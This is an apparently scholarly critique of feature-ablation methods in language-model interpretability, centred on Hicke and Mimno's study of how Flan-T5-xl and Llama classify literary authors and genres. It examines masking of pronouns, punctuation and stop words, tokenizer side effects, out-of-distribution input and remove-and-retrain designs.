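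### What is left of the claim about pronouns

Hicke and Mimno single out pronouns from the nine classes of stop word. Masking pronouns caused Flan-T5-xl's largest loss on both tasks, for withheld novels and for novels used in training. But pronouns are common, so the loss may only reflect the number of words masked.

As a second control for this problem, Hicke and Mimno compared the average number of words masked per sentence with the accuracy after masking for each class. On the author task, the correlation was below −0.9 for both large models, whether or not the novels had supplied training data. The number of masked words therefore accounts for more than 81% (0.9 squared) of the variation in accuracy between classes. They accept that this variation is largely due to how many words were masked, not to the importance of particular classes for authorship.

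On the genre task, the correlation was significant for novels used in training (below −0.7) but not for withheld novels. The paper therefore suggests that some classes have a disproportionate effect when a model generalises to new books. Noise could produce the same pattern. With nine classes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in size to be significant, and the withheld novels supplied only 300 sentences, compared with 1,500 from the others, so their accuracies may have been too imprecise to show the relationship. The classes also overlap, which makes their effects harder to separate. For example, "he" and "she" are on both the noun and pronoun lists, and "down" is on five lists.

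The evidence about pronouns looks different for each model:

| Model | Effect of masking pronouns: authors | Effect of masking pronouns: genres |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | Largest loss of the nine classes, but word counts explain most differences between classes | Largest loss, and unexpectedly large for the word count on withheld novels |
| Llama-3-8b | In line with the word count | Unexpectedly small for the word count on withheld novels |
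| SVM | Largest loss; no correlation with word counts reported | Largest loss; no correlation with word counts reported |
| Cosine delta | Largest loss; no correlation with word counts reported | Not the largest loss |

In Hicke and Mimno's own control, the number of masked words explains most of the differences for Flan-T5-xl on the author task, and the only sign that pronouns have a special role is in the genre task. This counts against their hypothesis that pronouns are important for detecting literary, and "particularly authorial", style.

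They suggest that pronouns don't stand out in Llama because it relies on memorised text, so masking any stop words mainly makes it harder to match a sentence with its source. Pronouns would then matter most in the models that have memorised nothing. This is possible, but Llama and Flan-T5-xl also differ in size, architecture and compression. The SVM and cosine delta results also lack the adjustment that changed the language models' results. If pronouns are the most common class, masking them could hurt a word-counting method most even if each pronoun were no more informative than a preposition.

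Differences in narration could plausibly explain the genre result for Flan-T5-xl. All six historical novels in the collection have third-person narrators, whereas several of the horror and fantasy novels, such as *Carmilla* and *Gulliver's Travels*, have first-person ones. The attention lists fit this pattern, since "I" scores high for horror and fantasy and low for historical fiction. Masking "I" and "me" would remove much of the evidence about the narrator. If so, the model does rely on pronouns, but the result may reflect who narrates these 30 books more than how each genre uses language.

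Pronouns are a plausible cue to other kinds of text too. *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews* (Reyes, 2026) lists personal pronoun frequency among the features that distinguish political speeches from interviews.

Pronouns also refer to participants in a sentence, which makes the effect of masking them hard to interpret. In "Then come with STOP", the reader no longer knows whom to follow. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) manipulated words such as "the" and "of" to study how models learn grammar, but left pronouns out for this reason. Pronouns often serve as a verb's subject or object, so a drop in performance after manipulating them might have reflected missing participants instead of missing cues to sentence structure.

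### Comparing the three methods

Hicke and Mimno treat the attention results for pronouns as further support for the ablation results, "once more reinforcing their importance". The table compares the findings for Flan-T5-xl.

| Feature | Attention | Contextual embeddings | Ablation on withheld novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Most common kind of stop word in the lists for both tasks | No separate result | Largest loss of the nine classes |
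| Punctuation | Slightly larger share of the lists for authors than for genres | No separate result | Small loss for authors, almost none for genres |
| Proper nouns | Frequent in the lists for authors, occasional for genres | No separate result | Average loss of 4.02% |
| Context and word order | No separate result | Correlated with accuracy for authors but not for genres | Large loss on both tasks |

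The embedding scores are averages over the whole vocabulary, so they can't be used to confirm or contradict the findings on pronouns, punctuation or names. That leaves two methods, and their agreement is extra evidence only if they aren't prone to the same errors.

Suppose attention analysis and ablation are each four times as likely to pick out pronouns when the model relies on them as when it does not. If the methods make errors independently, they are 16 times as likely to both pick out pronouns when the model relies on them. If they always make the same errors, the second result adds no evidence, and the factor stays at four.

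The two methods' agreement on pronouns is not independent evidence. Word frequency increases both the summed attention and the loss from masking, so both methods would tend to pick out a common class of words even if the model treated those words like any others. The methods also share a word list, a corpus and a single fine-tuned model for each task.

Both methods suggest that punctuation matters slightly more for classifying authors than for classifying genres, but neither difference is robust. The one in the attention lists comes from the low-scoring tokens, and the one in ablation comes from comparing a large test with a small one. If both were due to chance, they would still point in the same direction half the time.

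A trained probe would not have shown whether the classifier relied on features such as punctuation and capitals. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, fine-tuned three models from the same encoder to recognise who wrote scholarly papers. The models differed in how they compared passages, and the better two placed about four times as many of the right texts in their top 20 results as the third did. Yet probes recovered punctuation density, capitalisation and function-word frequency about equally well from every layer of all three models, and even from an ordinary encoder with no training in authorship.

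One of the two better models excluded punctuation tokens when it compared passages, although its encoder still processed them. To locate the information that affected the models' decisions, Kulumba and colleagues ran a passage by the wrong author through a model, replaced the internal states at one layer with those from a passage by the right author, and checked whether the model's ranking changed. The layers that affected the ranking differed between models, even though the probe results were much the same.

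Proper nouns are prominent in the attention lists but make little difference in the ablation. These results don't really conflict, because the attention lists for authors also cover novels used in training, where a familiar name can identify the book. The ablation figures cover only withheld novels.

The embedding and ablation results conflict more seriously over whether context matters in the genre task. The embeddings gave no sign that it does, but shuffling the words, which destroys their context, badly reduced accuracy. The embedding result rests on only five genres, so the ablation is better evidence that context matters, even if the strangeness of shuffled text exaggerates the drop in accuracy.

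Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses eight measures of how faithfully an explanation reflects a model, and argues that the idea of faithfulness leaves substantive choices open. One measure requires the scores assigned to words to predict how much the output will change after an edit, while another requires only that the scores correlate with the changes. An explanation whose scores were all double the correct values would do badly on the first measure and perfectly on the second.

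### The argument in four premises

Getting from a change in accuracy to a claim about reliance takes four premises, which Hicke and Mimno do not spell out:

1. The edit removes only the named feature.
2. The model can process the edited text normally.
3. A drop in accuracy measures how much the model relies on the feature.
4. If accuracy does not drop, the model does not rely on the feature.

A simple sum helps to show what each premise contributes:

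$$D=R+S+U-B$$

*D* is the observed drop in accuracy, and *R* is the part caused by losing the named feature. *S* is the damage from anything else the edit removed, and *U* is the damage from the edited text being unfamiliar to the model. *B* is the accuracy the model recovers by using a backup feature. These effects may interact rather than simply add up.

The first premise sets *S* to zero and the second sets *U* to zero. Under the third, *D* measures *R*, which also requires *B* to be negligible. The fourth is that *B* never cancels out *R*. Without these premises, a drop of six points could mean that the feature contributed all six, or that it contributed one and the edit did five points of other damage. Similarly, the score could stay the same because the feature contributed nothing, or because it contributed five points and a backup feature recovered them all.

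Each premise is open to objections. One objection to the first is that removing the apostrophe from "bed's" creates a different word, "beds". An edit can also remove less than it appears to. Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026), in *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, found that one word-counting classifier seemed insensitive to punctuation only because its default tokenizer had already discarded it. The literary study's packages also ran with default settings, so its SVM may not have received punctuation either.

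The second premise is doubtful because fine-tuning had not prepared the models for sentences full of STOP markers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes unfamiliar input as a flaw of perturbation methods in general. If the edited text's unfamiliarity alone causes errors, the third premise fails too. The fourth fails whenever a backup feature takes over.

Hicke and Mimno need the first three premises to conclude from the shuffled sentences that word order is very important. Their conclusions that capitals and punctuation do not indicate genre, and that proper nouns have little impact, depend mainly on the fourth.

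Their comparison of stop words with random words is more secure, because it subtracts one drop from another:

$$D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{stop}}$$

Both edits put the same number of markers into the same sentences, so the damage from unfamiliar text should be similar and mostly cancel out when the two are compared. The pronoun test had no such control. Masking as many random words as there are pronouns in each sentence would have tested directly whether pronouns matter more than other words.

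## Edits that remove more or less than the feature they name

The first premise in the argument from accuracy to reliance is that an edit removes the named feature and nothing else. The lamp sentence from *Oliver Twist* casts doubt on this premise. After Hicke and Mimno delete its eleven punctuation marks, it ends "leading the way upstairs your beds under the counter". Without quotation marks, nothing shows where the narrator stops and Mrs. Sowerberry starts speaking again. Removing the apostrophe also turns "bed's", short for "bed is", into a plural noun, so her last clause has no verb.

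Other contractions also turn into real words with different meanings. "We'll" becomes "well", "she'll" becomes "shell" and "we're" becomes "were". This mainly affects dialogue, because contractions are most common in speech. Possessives change too. The Shapley word lists, which Hicke and Mimno also stripped of punctuation, include "carmillas", "poirots" and "pigkilling".

The last of these comes from a hyphenated word. If the ablation treated dashes like that hyphen, it also fused the words on either side of each dash. Authors who use many dashes would then lose the most words, and a large drop in accuracy for them would look like proof that the model relies on their punctuation, even if the fused words had caused it.

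Lowercasing also makes some names identical to ordinary words. The tokens most distinctive of Rider Haggard include "Good" and "Job", both characters in his novels, and Dickens's list includes "Rose". English spelling rules determine most capitals, leaving authors little room for personal habits, so a drop in performance after lowercasing may have more to do with names than with what Hicke and Mimno call capitalization patterns.

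Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* that capitals make words stand out to a model. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 neutral sentences and asked which word it had focused on most. It named a preselected word 12.6% of the time in ordinary text and 59.6% of the time when that word began with a capital. A model's answer is weak evidence about its internal processing, so they also measured attention on question-answering tasks. Putting the whole text in lower case changed attention to the answer by less than 0.4 percentage points, while alternating capitals and small letters within the answer raised it by up to 2.77 points and lowered accuracy. Lowercasing therefore seems to be one of the less disruptive changes of case, at least for models not fine-tuned to recognise authors.

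### Which words count as pronouns

The pronoun edit uses a word list that doesn't match what most readers would call pronouns. Only 24 of the list's 45 entries are personal pronouns, even counting possessive and reflexive forms such as "hers" and "himself". The others include "own", "such", "more", "most", "few" and "same". The edit also masks "that" wherever it occurs, including in "he said that he would come", where it is a conjunction.

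The list also omits "my", "our", "your" and "their", which Hicke and Mimno class only as determiners, although it includes "his" and "her". "Us" is missing from all their lists. A sentence with a first-person narrator can therefore keep "my", "our" and "us" after the edit, while a sentence about a man or a woman loses every "he", "his", "she" and "her". If the model uses pronouns to tell first-person from third-person narration, the edit removes only part of the evidence, and removes more of it from third-person narration than from first-person. Of the four pronouns that the attention analysis found most distinctive of male authors, the edit masks "we" and "his" but not "us" and "our".

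The noun edit masks "he" and "she", along with "in", "but", "if" and "have". In the lamp sentence, the only word it would mask is "up". The overlap with the pronoun edit makes the classes harder to compare. If masking "he" and "she" lowers the model's performance, the noun edit lowers it too, and the effect of masking pronouns stands out less than it should. The verb edit has a similar problem because its list includes "s", which masks the verb in "bed's" but also every possessive, as in "Lady Audley's secret".

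These lists seem to sort words by the parts of speech they can be, regardless of how a given sentence uses them. Hicke and Mimno found proper nouns with a tagger that takes the sentence into account, and they could have used it for the other classes. But even the proper-noun edit leaves part of a character's identity in the text. "Mrs. Sowerberry" becomes "Mrs." followed by a marker, which is still evidence that the speaker is a married woman.

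### The same word in different tokens

An edit can change which token the model receives for a word without changing the word's spelling. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, explain that most tokenizers store a common word twice, once with the space before it and once without, and that the two entries have separately trained embeddings. In the lamp sentence, "your" directly follows a quotation mark. Deleting the mark leaves "your" after a space, so a tokenizer of this kind switches to the entry that includes the space.

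Sometimes a word's forms with and without a leading space have no tokens in common. In cl100k, a tokenizer that OpenAI released in 2022, "together" is a single token after a space but "to" plus "gether" otherwise. Land and Meister found 5,178 words that are a single token in one form and split in the other. With capitalization, a word can have as many as six variants. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "strawberry", for which GPT-4 receives different tokens depending on capitals, spaces and neighbouring symbols.

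The harm is probably small for common words, since each form occurs often in training. Land and Meister trained language models with a scheme that represents a whole word the same way whatever comes before it. In English, this lowered prediction error by less than 1%, from 0.885 to 0.877 bits per byte with one standard method of building the vocabulary. Rare words may suffer more, because one of their forms may barely appear in training.

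Replacing masked words with markers is a bigger change, because T5's tokenizer handles the markers' angle brackets badly. *GIRT-Model* (2024) reports that the tokenizer produced an "unknown" token for a comment marker containing these brackets, and *Improving Generalization in Language Model-Based Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (2023) reports adding the "less than" sign to its vocabulary. Hicke and Mimno don't mention adding to the vocabulary, so masking a single "the" probably replaced one token with several, at least one of them meaningless.

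Longer inputs could also be cut off. Hicke and Mimno limited inputs to 120 tokens during fine-tuning. Suppose the same limit applied in testing and each marker takes four tokens. A 50-word sentence with 24 stop words would then need 96 tokens for the markers and at least 26 for the other words, which exceeds the limit even before counting punctuation and the prompt. The model would not receive the end of the sentence, and any resulting drop in accuracy would look like an effect of replacing the stop words.

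### Punctuation that was already gone

An edit can also remove nothing. Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam showed this in a study of what happens to dialogue act labels when software tidies a transcript by deleting punctuation and hesitations. These labels are a standard way of describing what each utterance does in a conversation, such as asking a question, holding the speaker's turn, or showing that someone is listening (a backchannel, such as "uh-huh").

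They trained six classifiers on each of three collections, Switchboard (telephone calls), MRDA (meetings) and SLUE-HVB (call-centre conversations). Five were neural networks such as BERT and GPT-2, and the sixth was a linear model that counted words and pairs of words. They prepared nine versions of the transcripts and trained and tested the classifiers separately on each version, so a drop in score can't be explained by the classifiers being unfamiliar with the edited text. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

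The linear model seemed indifferent to punctuation. Removing it lowered macro-F1 by 0.0002 on Switchboard and by 0.0000 on MRDA. But its default tokenizer had already discarded the punctuation, so Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam repeated the test with a tokenizer that kept punctuation and capitals:

| Collection | Loss with default tokenizer | Macro-F1 with new tokenizer | Loss with new tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
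| Switchboard | 0.0002 | 0.360 | 0.036 |
| MRDA | 0.0000 | 0.494 | 0.078 |

The new tokenizer also improved the linear model's scores on unedited text, from 0.311 to 0.360 on Switchboard and from 0.409 to 0.494 on MRDA. Removing the punctuation again eliminated most of that gain, so punctuation contributed more to it than capitals did.

Across all 18 combinations of classifier and collection, removing punctuation lowered the score in 11 and left it unchanged in seven. Six of those seven must be the SLUE-HVB results, because those transcripts contained no punctuation. The seventh is evidently the linear model on MRDA, where the classifier also had no punctuation to lose.

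The literary study's support vector machine also ran with default settings and may have had the same problem. If its word counts left out punctuation and capitals, we can't tell from its accuracy after those edits whether either feature would have helped it. The language models' losses in accuracy would then seem specific to language models, when the simpler method had no access to the same evidence.

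### Fillers that were the class

Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam also removed "fillers", using a list of nine expressions that included "um", "uh", "mhm", "uh-huh" and "huh". In SLUE-HVB, this left 38 of the 50 backchannel utterances empty. Removing semicolons from Dickens takes away one cue that might help a classifier recognise him, but removing the fillers from these 38 utterances left nothing to classify.

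After the edit, the linear model still found 12 of the 16 backchannels in the test set, but its false alarms rose from 22 to about 118. Its precision, the share of its backchannel labels that were correct, therefore fell from 0.353 to 0.092. The model had probably learned to label empty utterances as backchannels, and the edit had emptied other utterances too. The class's F1 score fell from 0.480 to 0.163. Averaged over 16 classes, that drop accounts for about 0.020 of the total loss of 0.053, so more than a third of the apparent effect of fillers came from a class with only 16 of the roughly 6,100 test utterances.

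When Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam cut the list of deleted words to "um", "uh" and "erm", the deletion emptied no backchannels in SLUE-HVB, and the loss almost disappeared for the four neural models with normal baseline scores. On MRDA, deleting these three words still lowered the scores of all six classifiers, by 0.015 to 0.039. They take this as evidence that hesitations are useful cues in meetings. That is plausible, but MRDA also has a class for utterances that hold the speaker's turn, and some of these can consist only of "um", so the deletion would empty them. They report how many backchannels the shorter list emptied, but not how many turn-holding utterances.

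The same list can also remove different text from different collections. Switchboard transcripts have spaces around the hyphen in "uh-huh", so the shorter list deletes "uh" and leaves "huh". Researchers can easily check for such problems by counting how many texts an edit changes or empties in each class and reading a sample of the results.

### Information stored at punctuation marks

Deleting only a comma may also remove information about the surrounding words, because the comma's contextual embedding can contain it. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text they could reconstruct from the internal states at a single token.

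They ran text through a language model and collected one token's states from every layer. A small trained network combined these into a single vector, *e*<sub>i</sub>, and a trainable copy of the language model then tried to reproduce everything before the token. The score for token *i* is

$$C_i=-\log P(w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

where *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>i−1</sub> are the preceding tokens. A low score means that the earlier text is easy to recover. On fragments of Wikipedia, determiners (such as "the") and punctuation had the lowest average scores in every model they examined, from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Nouns had some of the highest. A noun gives away more about a text's subject than a comma does, so the comma's advantage must come from what the model has added at that position.

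This evidence comes from a trained probe, and a model may not use what a probe can find. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore deleted the tokens from the text and measured accuracy on the benchmarks MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong, in which a few relevant facts are hidden in long passages from books.

| Model | MMLU: original | MMLU: no punctuation | MMLU: no stop words | BABILong: original | BABILong: no punctuation | BABILong: no stop words |
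|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 34.7% | 42.0% | 37.7% | 33.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 35.9% | 37.3% | 32.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 36.5% | 38.8% | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 33.2% | 36.6% | 33.3% | 32.6% |

Razzhigaev and colleagues link these losses to the information stored at the deleted tokens. But deleting "not" or the boundary between two sentences would lower a model's accuracy even if it stored nothing there. They tried to rule this out by having GPT-4o delete only the stop words and punctuation that it judged unnecessary to the meaning. Accuracy still fell, but on BABILong this selective deletion lowered the accuracy of Mistral and Qwen slightly more than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark did. Fewer deletions should not lower accuracy more, so GPT-4o may have changed the long texts in some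 other way.

A better test leaves the text alone and changes only the states at the punctuation marks. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes such a test on Pythia-2.8b, using reviews that contained a comma and that the model had correctly classified as positive or negative. At each layer, the researchers replaced the state at every comma with the average comma state from the whole dataset. Accuracy fell by 19% from 100%. When they removed only the sentiment direction from those states, accuracy fell by 18%. Because the two losses are so similar, most of the damage probably came from losing sentiment information rather than from disturbing the comma states in general.

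### Three models, three results

Models differ in how much they depend on these positions. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned three models to answer true, false or unknown to short logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The models reached 93% to 96% accuracy. The researchers then set internal states to zero, one layer at a time. They counted the full stops and question marks as necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed when only those positions were zeroed, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high when everything else was zeroed.

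In GPT-2, the smallest model, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers, compared with 1 of 24 in DeepSeek and none in Gemma. Punctuation was sufficient in three of Gemma's layers, but it was not necessary there because the other positions also contained enough information to answer.

The position of the punctuation may partly explain the GPT-2 result. In the model's last five layers, the question mark alone was enough. But the example prompt ends with a question mark, and classifiers built on decoder-only models usually take their answer from the last position, so any token there could have given the same result. Zeroing is also a drastic intervention that can ruin accuracy even when the necessary information is still present. At one layer, the question mark was sufficient by itself, yet zeroing only the full stops ruined accuracy. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that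 the remaining tokens "dilute" the question mark, and accuracy did fall as they restored more of those tokens.

Their other experiment avoids both problems. They replaced the state at the first full stop of one puzzle, after "Dave is nice", with the state from another puzzle, after "Ben is purple". Then they asked whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek's answers matched the inserted sentence a little over 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% of the time at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma's answers hardly changed. So in DeepSeek and GPT-2, the full stop contained a usable summary of the preceding sentence around layer 4. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma differs because of its longer context window or its training by distillation, but the three models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

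### Reading a punctuation ablation

Deleting punctuation removes evidence of the author's punctuation habits, but it also changes some words and tokens, blurs the boundaries between clauses and speakers, and removes positions where the model might have stored information about other words. Any of these changes could lower accuracy, and only a drop caused by losing the author's habits would support a claim about how Dickens punctuates.

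The loss of storage may matter less than the experiments on internal states suggest. Those experiments damage the states at a comma after the model has started using them. If the comma is deleted from the text instead, the model processes the sentence without it from the start and may store the same information at the next "and" or "the". This would fit the MMLU results, where removing all punctuation lowered the four models' accuracy by only about one percentage point. Masking a stop word differs from deleting it, because the marker leaves a position that the model could use for storage.

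The concern also applies more directly to Llama than to Flan-T5-xl, where there is less reason to expect such storage. All the models in these experiments are decoder-only, so the full stop is the first token at which the whole sentence is available. In T5's encoder, the whole sentence is available at every token from the first layer. Full stops and commas receive a lot of attention in Flan-T5-xl, but that could be because they are attention sinks.

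Hicke and Mimno's genre results partly check for all these side effects. Deleting punctuation from the genre sentences also damages contractions, changes tokens and removes positions where the model may store information, yet it hardly affected accuracy. The side effects may therefore be modest, which makes it more likely that the small drop in accuracy at identifying authors reflects punctuation habits. But choosing among 27 authors may take finer evidence than choosing among five genres, so the same damage to the words could lower the author classifier's accuracy more.

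## Testing on unfamiliar text, and retraining instead

The second premise, that the model can process the edited text normally, remains in doubt even when an edit removes exactly the intended feature. When accuracy drops on a sentence with twelve STOP markers, it drops both because the model has lost the information in the stop words and because it never learned to handle that kind of text.

The second effect can be far larger than the first. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed this with photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier, a ResNet-50, was 76.68% accurate on ordinary pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of each picture with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on pictures edited in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the pictures was still there,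 but the original model could not use it.

The two designs are a test-time ablation and a retrained ablation. Let *A*<sub>ne</sub> be the accuracy of a model trained on normal inputs and tested on edited ones, and name the other combinations in the same way. Then

$$A_{nn}-A_{ne}=(A_{nn}-A_{ee})+(A_{ee}-A_{ne})$$

The left side is the loss in a test-time ablation. The first bracket is the loss in a retrained ablation, and the second is the part of the loss that training on edited inputs recovers. For the photographs, the total loss of 76.18 points splits into 13.15 and 63.03, so retraining recovers 83% of it. Some of that recovery may not be due to unfamiliarity, because the new models may also have learned features that the first one ignored. Hicke and Mimno measured only the test-time loss.

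### A response that training never settled

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when test-time ablation changes a particular trained model's prediction, replacing the words is clearly the cause. They object to the method for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to unfamiliar input may come from something else.

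They imagine a BERT model that has learned to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves only a mask token, so every measure of importance compares the prediction for a word with the prediction for that token. No training example determined the prediction for the mask token, which depends largely on the model's random starting weights and on settings the developers chose for other reasons.

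This suggests checking the literary classifier by fine-tuning Flan-T5-xl several times and comparing how much accuracy each run loses on sentences full of STOP markers. The runs might agree closely on normal sentences but lose very different amounts of accuracy on these. If so, much of the loss in any one run would come from random variation in training. Hicke and Mimno trained each model once, so their results can't show whether this happens.

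Unfamiliar input can also push a model towards particular answers, which researchers call missingness bias. In an example from Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. It then answers "healthy" after the researchers black out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class before and after the edit:

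$$\text{bias}=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of unedited inputs that the model assigns to class *k*, and *q*<sub>k</sub> is the share of edited ones. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same. If a model splits its answers equally between two classes and editing the inputs changes the split to 80% and 20%, the bias is 0.19.

The same calculation would be easy to do across the 27 authors. If masking makes the model name a scapegoat such as George Gissing much more often, part of the loss comes from this default answer. Such a skew would not be a reasonable response to weak evidence, because every author supplied the same number of sentences and so there is no most common author to fall back on.

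Sridhar and colleagues also tested remedies, including on Llama-3.1-8B, which answered medical exam questions with up to 90% of the words replaced by a marker. Fine-tuning on text with about half the words replaced left a bias of 0.170 on one set of questions and 0.152 on the other, so retraining doesn't always remove a language model's bias from missing words. The same remedy left a bias of less than 0.03 on all six of their image and tabular datasets.

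Their own method leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output scores *z*:

$$z'=Wz+b$$

They choose *W* and *b* so that the corrected prediction for an edited input matches the model's original prediction for the unedited one. The correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did, and it improved accuracy at every level of masking. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. With 27 authors, the correction has 756 adjustable numbers, so fitting it would take a fair number of edited sentences, separate from those in the test.

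### Deletion, markers, replacement and blocked attention

The amount of unfamiliarity depends on how the researcher removes a word. Take "me" in "Then come with me":

| Method | What the model receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Then come with" | The text is shorter, and words on either side of a gap become neighbours |
| Marker | "Then come with STOP" | The marker is new input unless training included it |
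| Replacement | "Then come with him", or an average over several likely words | The new word brings evidence of its own |
| Blocked attention | The original words, but no other position can draw on "me" | The pattern of attention is one that never occurred in training |

Hase and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks, judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, ten times each. They removed the same random tokens with every method, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention, and averaging over likely replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

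The poor result for replacement is surprising, since replacement produces the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar the edited text is, but replacement can also lower accuracy by adding false evidence. For example, it might fill the gap in "The film was ___" with "dull" when the reviewer wrote "superb".

The good result for mask tokens doesn't apply to STOP. BERT and RoBERTa learned to handle their mask tokens in pre-training. T5's nearest equivalents are its placeholders, and the author prompt already uses one to show where the name belongs. T5 was also pre-trained with 15% of the tokens missing, whereas masking the stop words in the lamp sentence removes nearly half the words.

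Yang and colleagues compared deletion with blocked attention in their 2026 study of function words. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on Wikipedia and tested them on pairs of sentences from the grammar benchmark BLiMP. In one version of the test, they deleted 116 function words from the sentences, so a sentence about a dog in a garden became "dog happily chasing dog garden". In the other, they blocked attention to and from those words, which left an empty position where each one had been.

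Deletion lowered accuracy more. Yang and colleagues conclude that the positions of function words are useful even without the words themselves. The model's unfamiliarity with edited text may also contribute. When Hase and colleagues included edited texts in BERT's training, the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared, which would be odd if deletion always destroyed more information.

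Blocking attention gave less stable results. The largest average loss occurred in models trained on text in which every function word had ten invented variants, but this loss was not statistically significant across the three training runs.

The study also controls for unfamiliarity by including models trained on text with function words in the usual places but chosen at random. Sentences without function words were as new to these models as to the ones trained on normal English, but the normal models lost more accuracy. Unfamiliarity alone would probably have affected both groups about equally, so the normal models' extra loss is evidence that they used function words. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models trained on random function words started at 67.0% accuracy instead of 72.7%, so they had less room to fall before reaching the 50% expected from guessing.

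### What retraining measures

Yang and colleagues also trained models on text with all function words removed, using a tokenizer built for that text, and tested them on sentences edited the same way. Accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 72.7% for normal training and testing. Because the models were trained on text in the same form as the test sentences, the 12-point drop measures how much function words contribute to learning this kind of grammar.

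The loss was concentrated in areas such as irregular verb forms, where accuracy fell from 89.7% to 59.1%, probably because a word like "had" makes "broken" correct instead of "broke". Accuracy stayed at 94.8% on the choice between words such as "himself" and "herself".

A retrained ablation thus measures how much useful information remains in the edited text for a model of a given kind. It doesn't show what the original model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different model, and their own demonstration with artificial data illustrates how much this can matter. Each example consisted of 16 numbers,

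$$x=\frac{az}{10}+d\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

and its class depended on whether *z* was above zero. Only four entries of *a* differ from zero, so only four of the 16 numbers contain any trace of *z*. The term *η* is random noise that all 16 share in different proportions, and *ε* is a little extra noise.

Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 numbers without *z* first. The original linear model soon lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until the researchers began removing the four informative numbers. The formula implies that the original model used the 12 numbers, although Hooker and colleagues treat its loss of accuracy as a false alarm. The shared noise is large compared with the signal, and a linear model can estimate it from the 12 numbers and subtract it from the other four. Removing the 12 disrupts this subtraction, but a retrained model can cancel the noise by combining the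 remaining four. On the counterfactual definition, the original model therefore relied on the 12 numbers, and retraining hid this.

The method can still be useful for its intended purpose, evaluating rankings of important inputs. Hooker and colleagues, who designed it, call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher removes the top-ranked inputs from both training and test data, trains a new model, and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does after removing random inputs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), a critique, reports that the method is widely adopted but that the choice of the best measure is still contentious.

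Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it", a retrained model can still recognise a favourable review after "great" is masked, because "liked" remains. They therefore recalculate the ranking of words after each round of masking and retraining, so that "liked" can move to the top and be masked next. They replace words with mask tokens instead of deleting them because deletion would change the length of the text, which might itself be informative.

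Retraining also adds noise, because every comparison involves at least two training runs. Smith, Peters and Reiter (2024), in *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models*, fine-tuned BERT on posts from a German gambling forum, with and without punctuation. On their largest training set, the F1 score was 0.70 with punctuation and 0.45 without it. On a smaller balanced set, it was 0.70 with punctuation and 0.71 without it. They conclude that keeping punctuation helped overall, but the scores varied so much between the five splits of the data that even the 0.25 difference has a standard error of about 0.19. Hooker and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues both averaged five runs.

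For large language models, "retraining" usually means repeating only the fine-tuning. The pre-trained weights still come from normal text, so altered text can remain somewhat unfamiliar to the model, as may have happened when Llama answered the medical questions. Training from scratch avoids this, but the resulting models are much smaller and encode less knowledge. Madsen and colleagues thought even repeated fine-tuning would be difficult for models like T5.

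Another option is to train one model on both kinds of text. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on edited text, while accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach. It uses Madsen and colleagues' recursive procedure without retraining at each step, and checks whether each masked text still resembles the training data.

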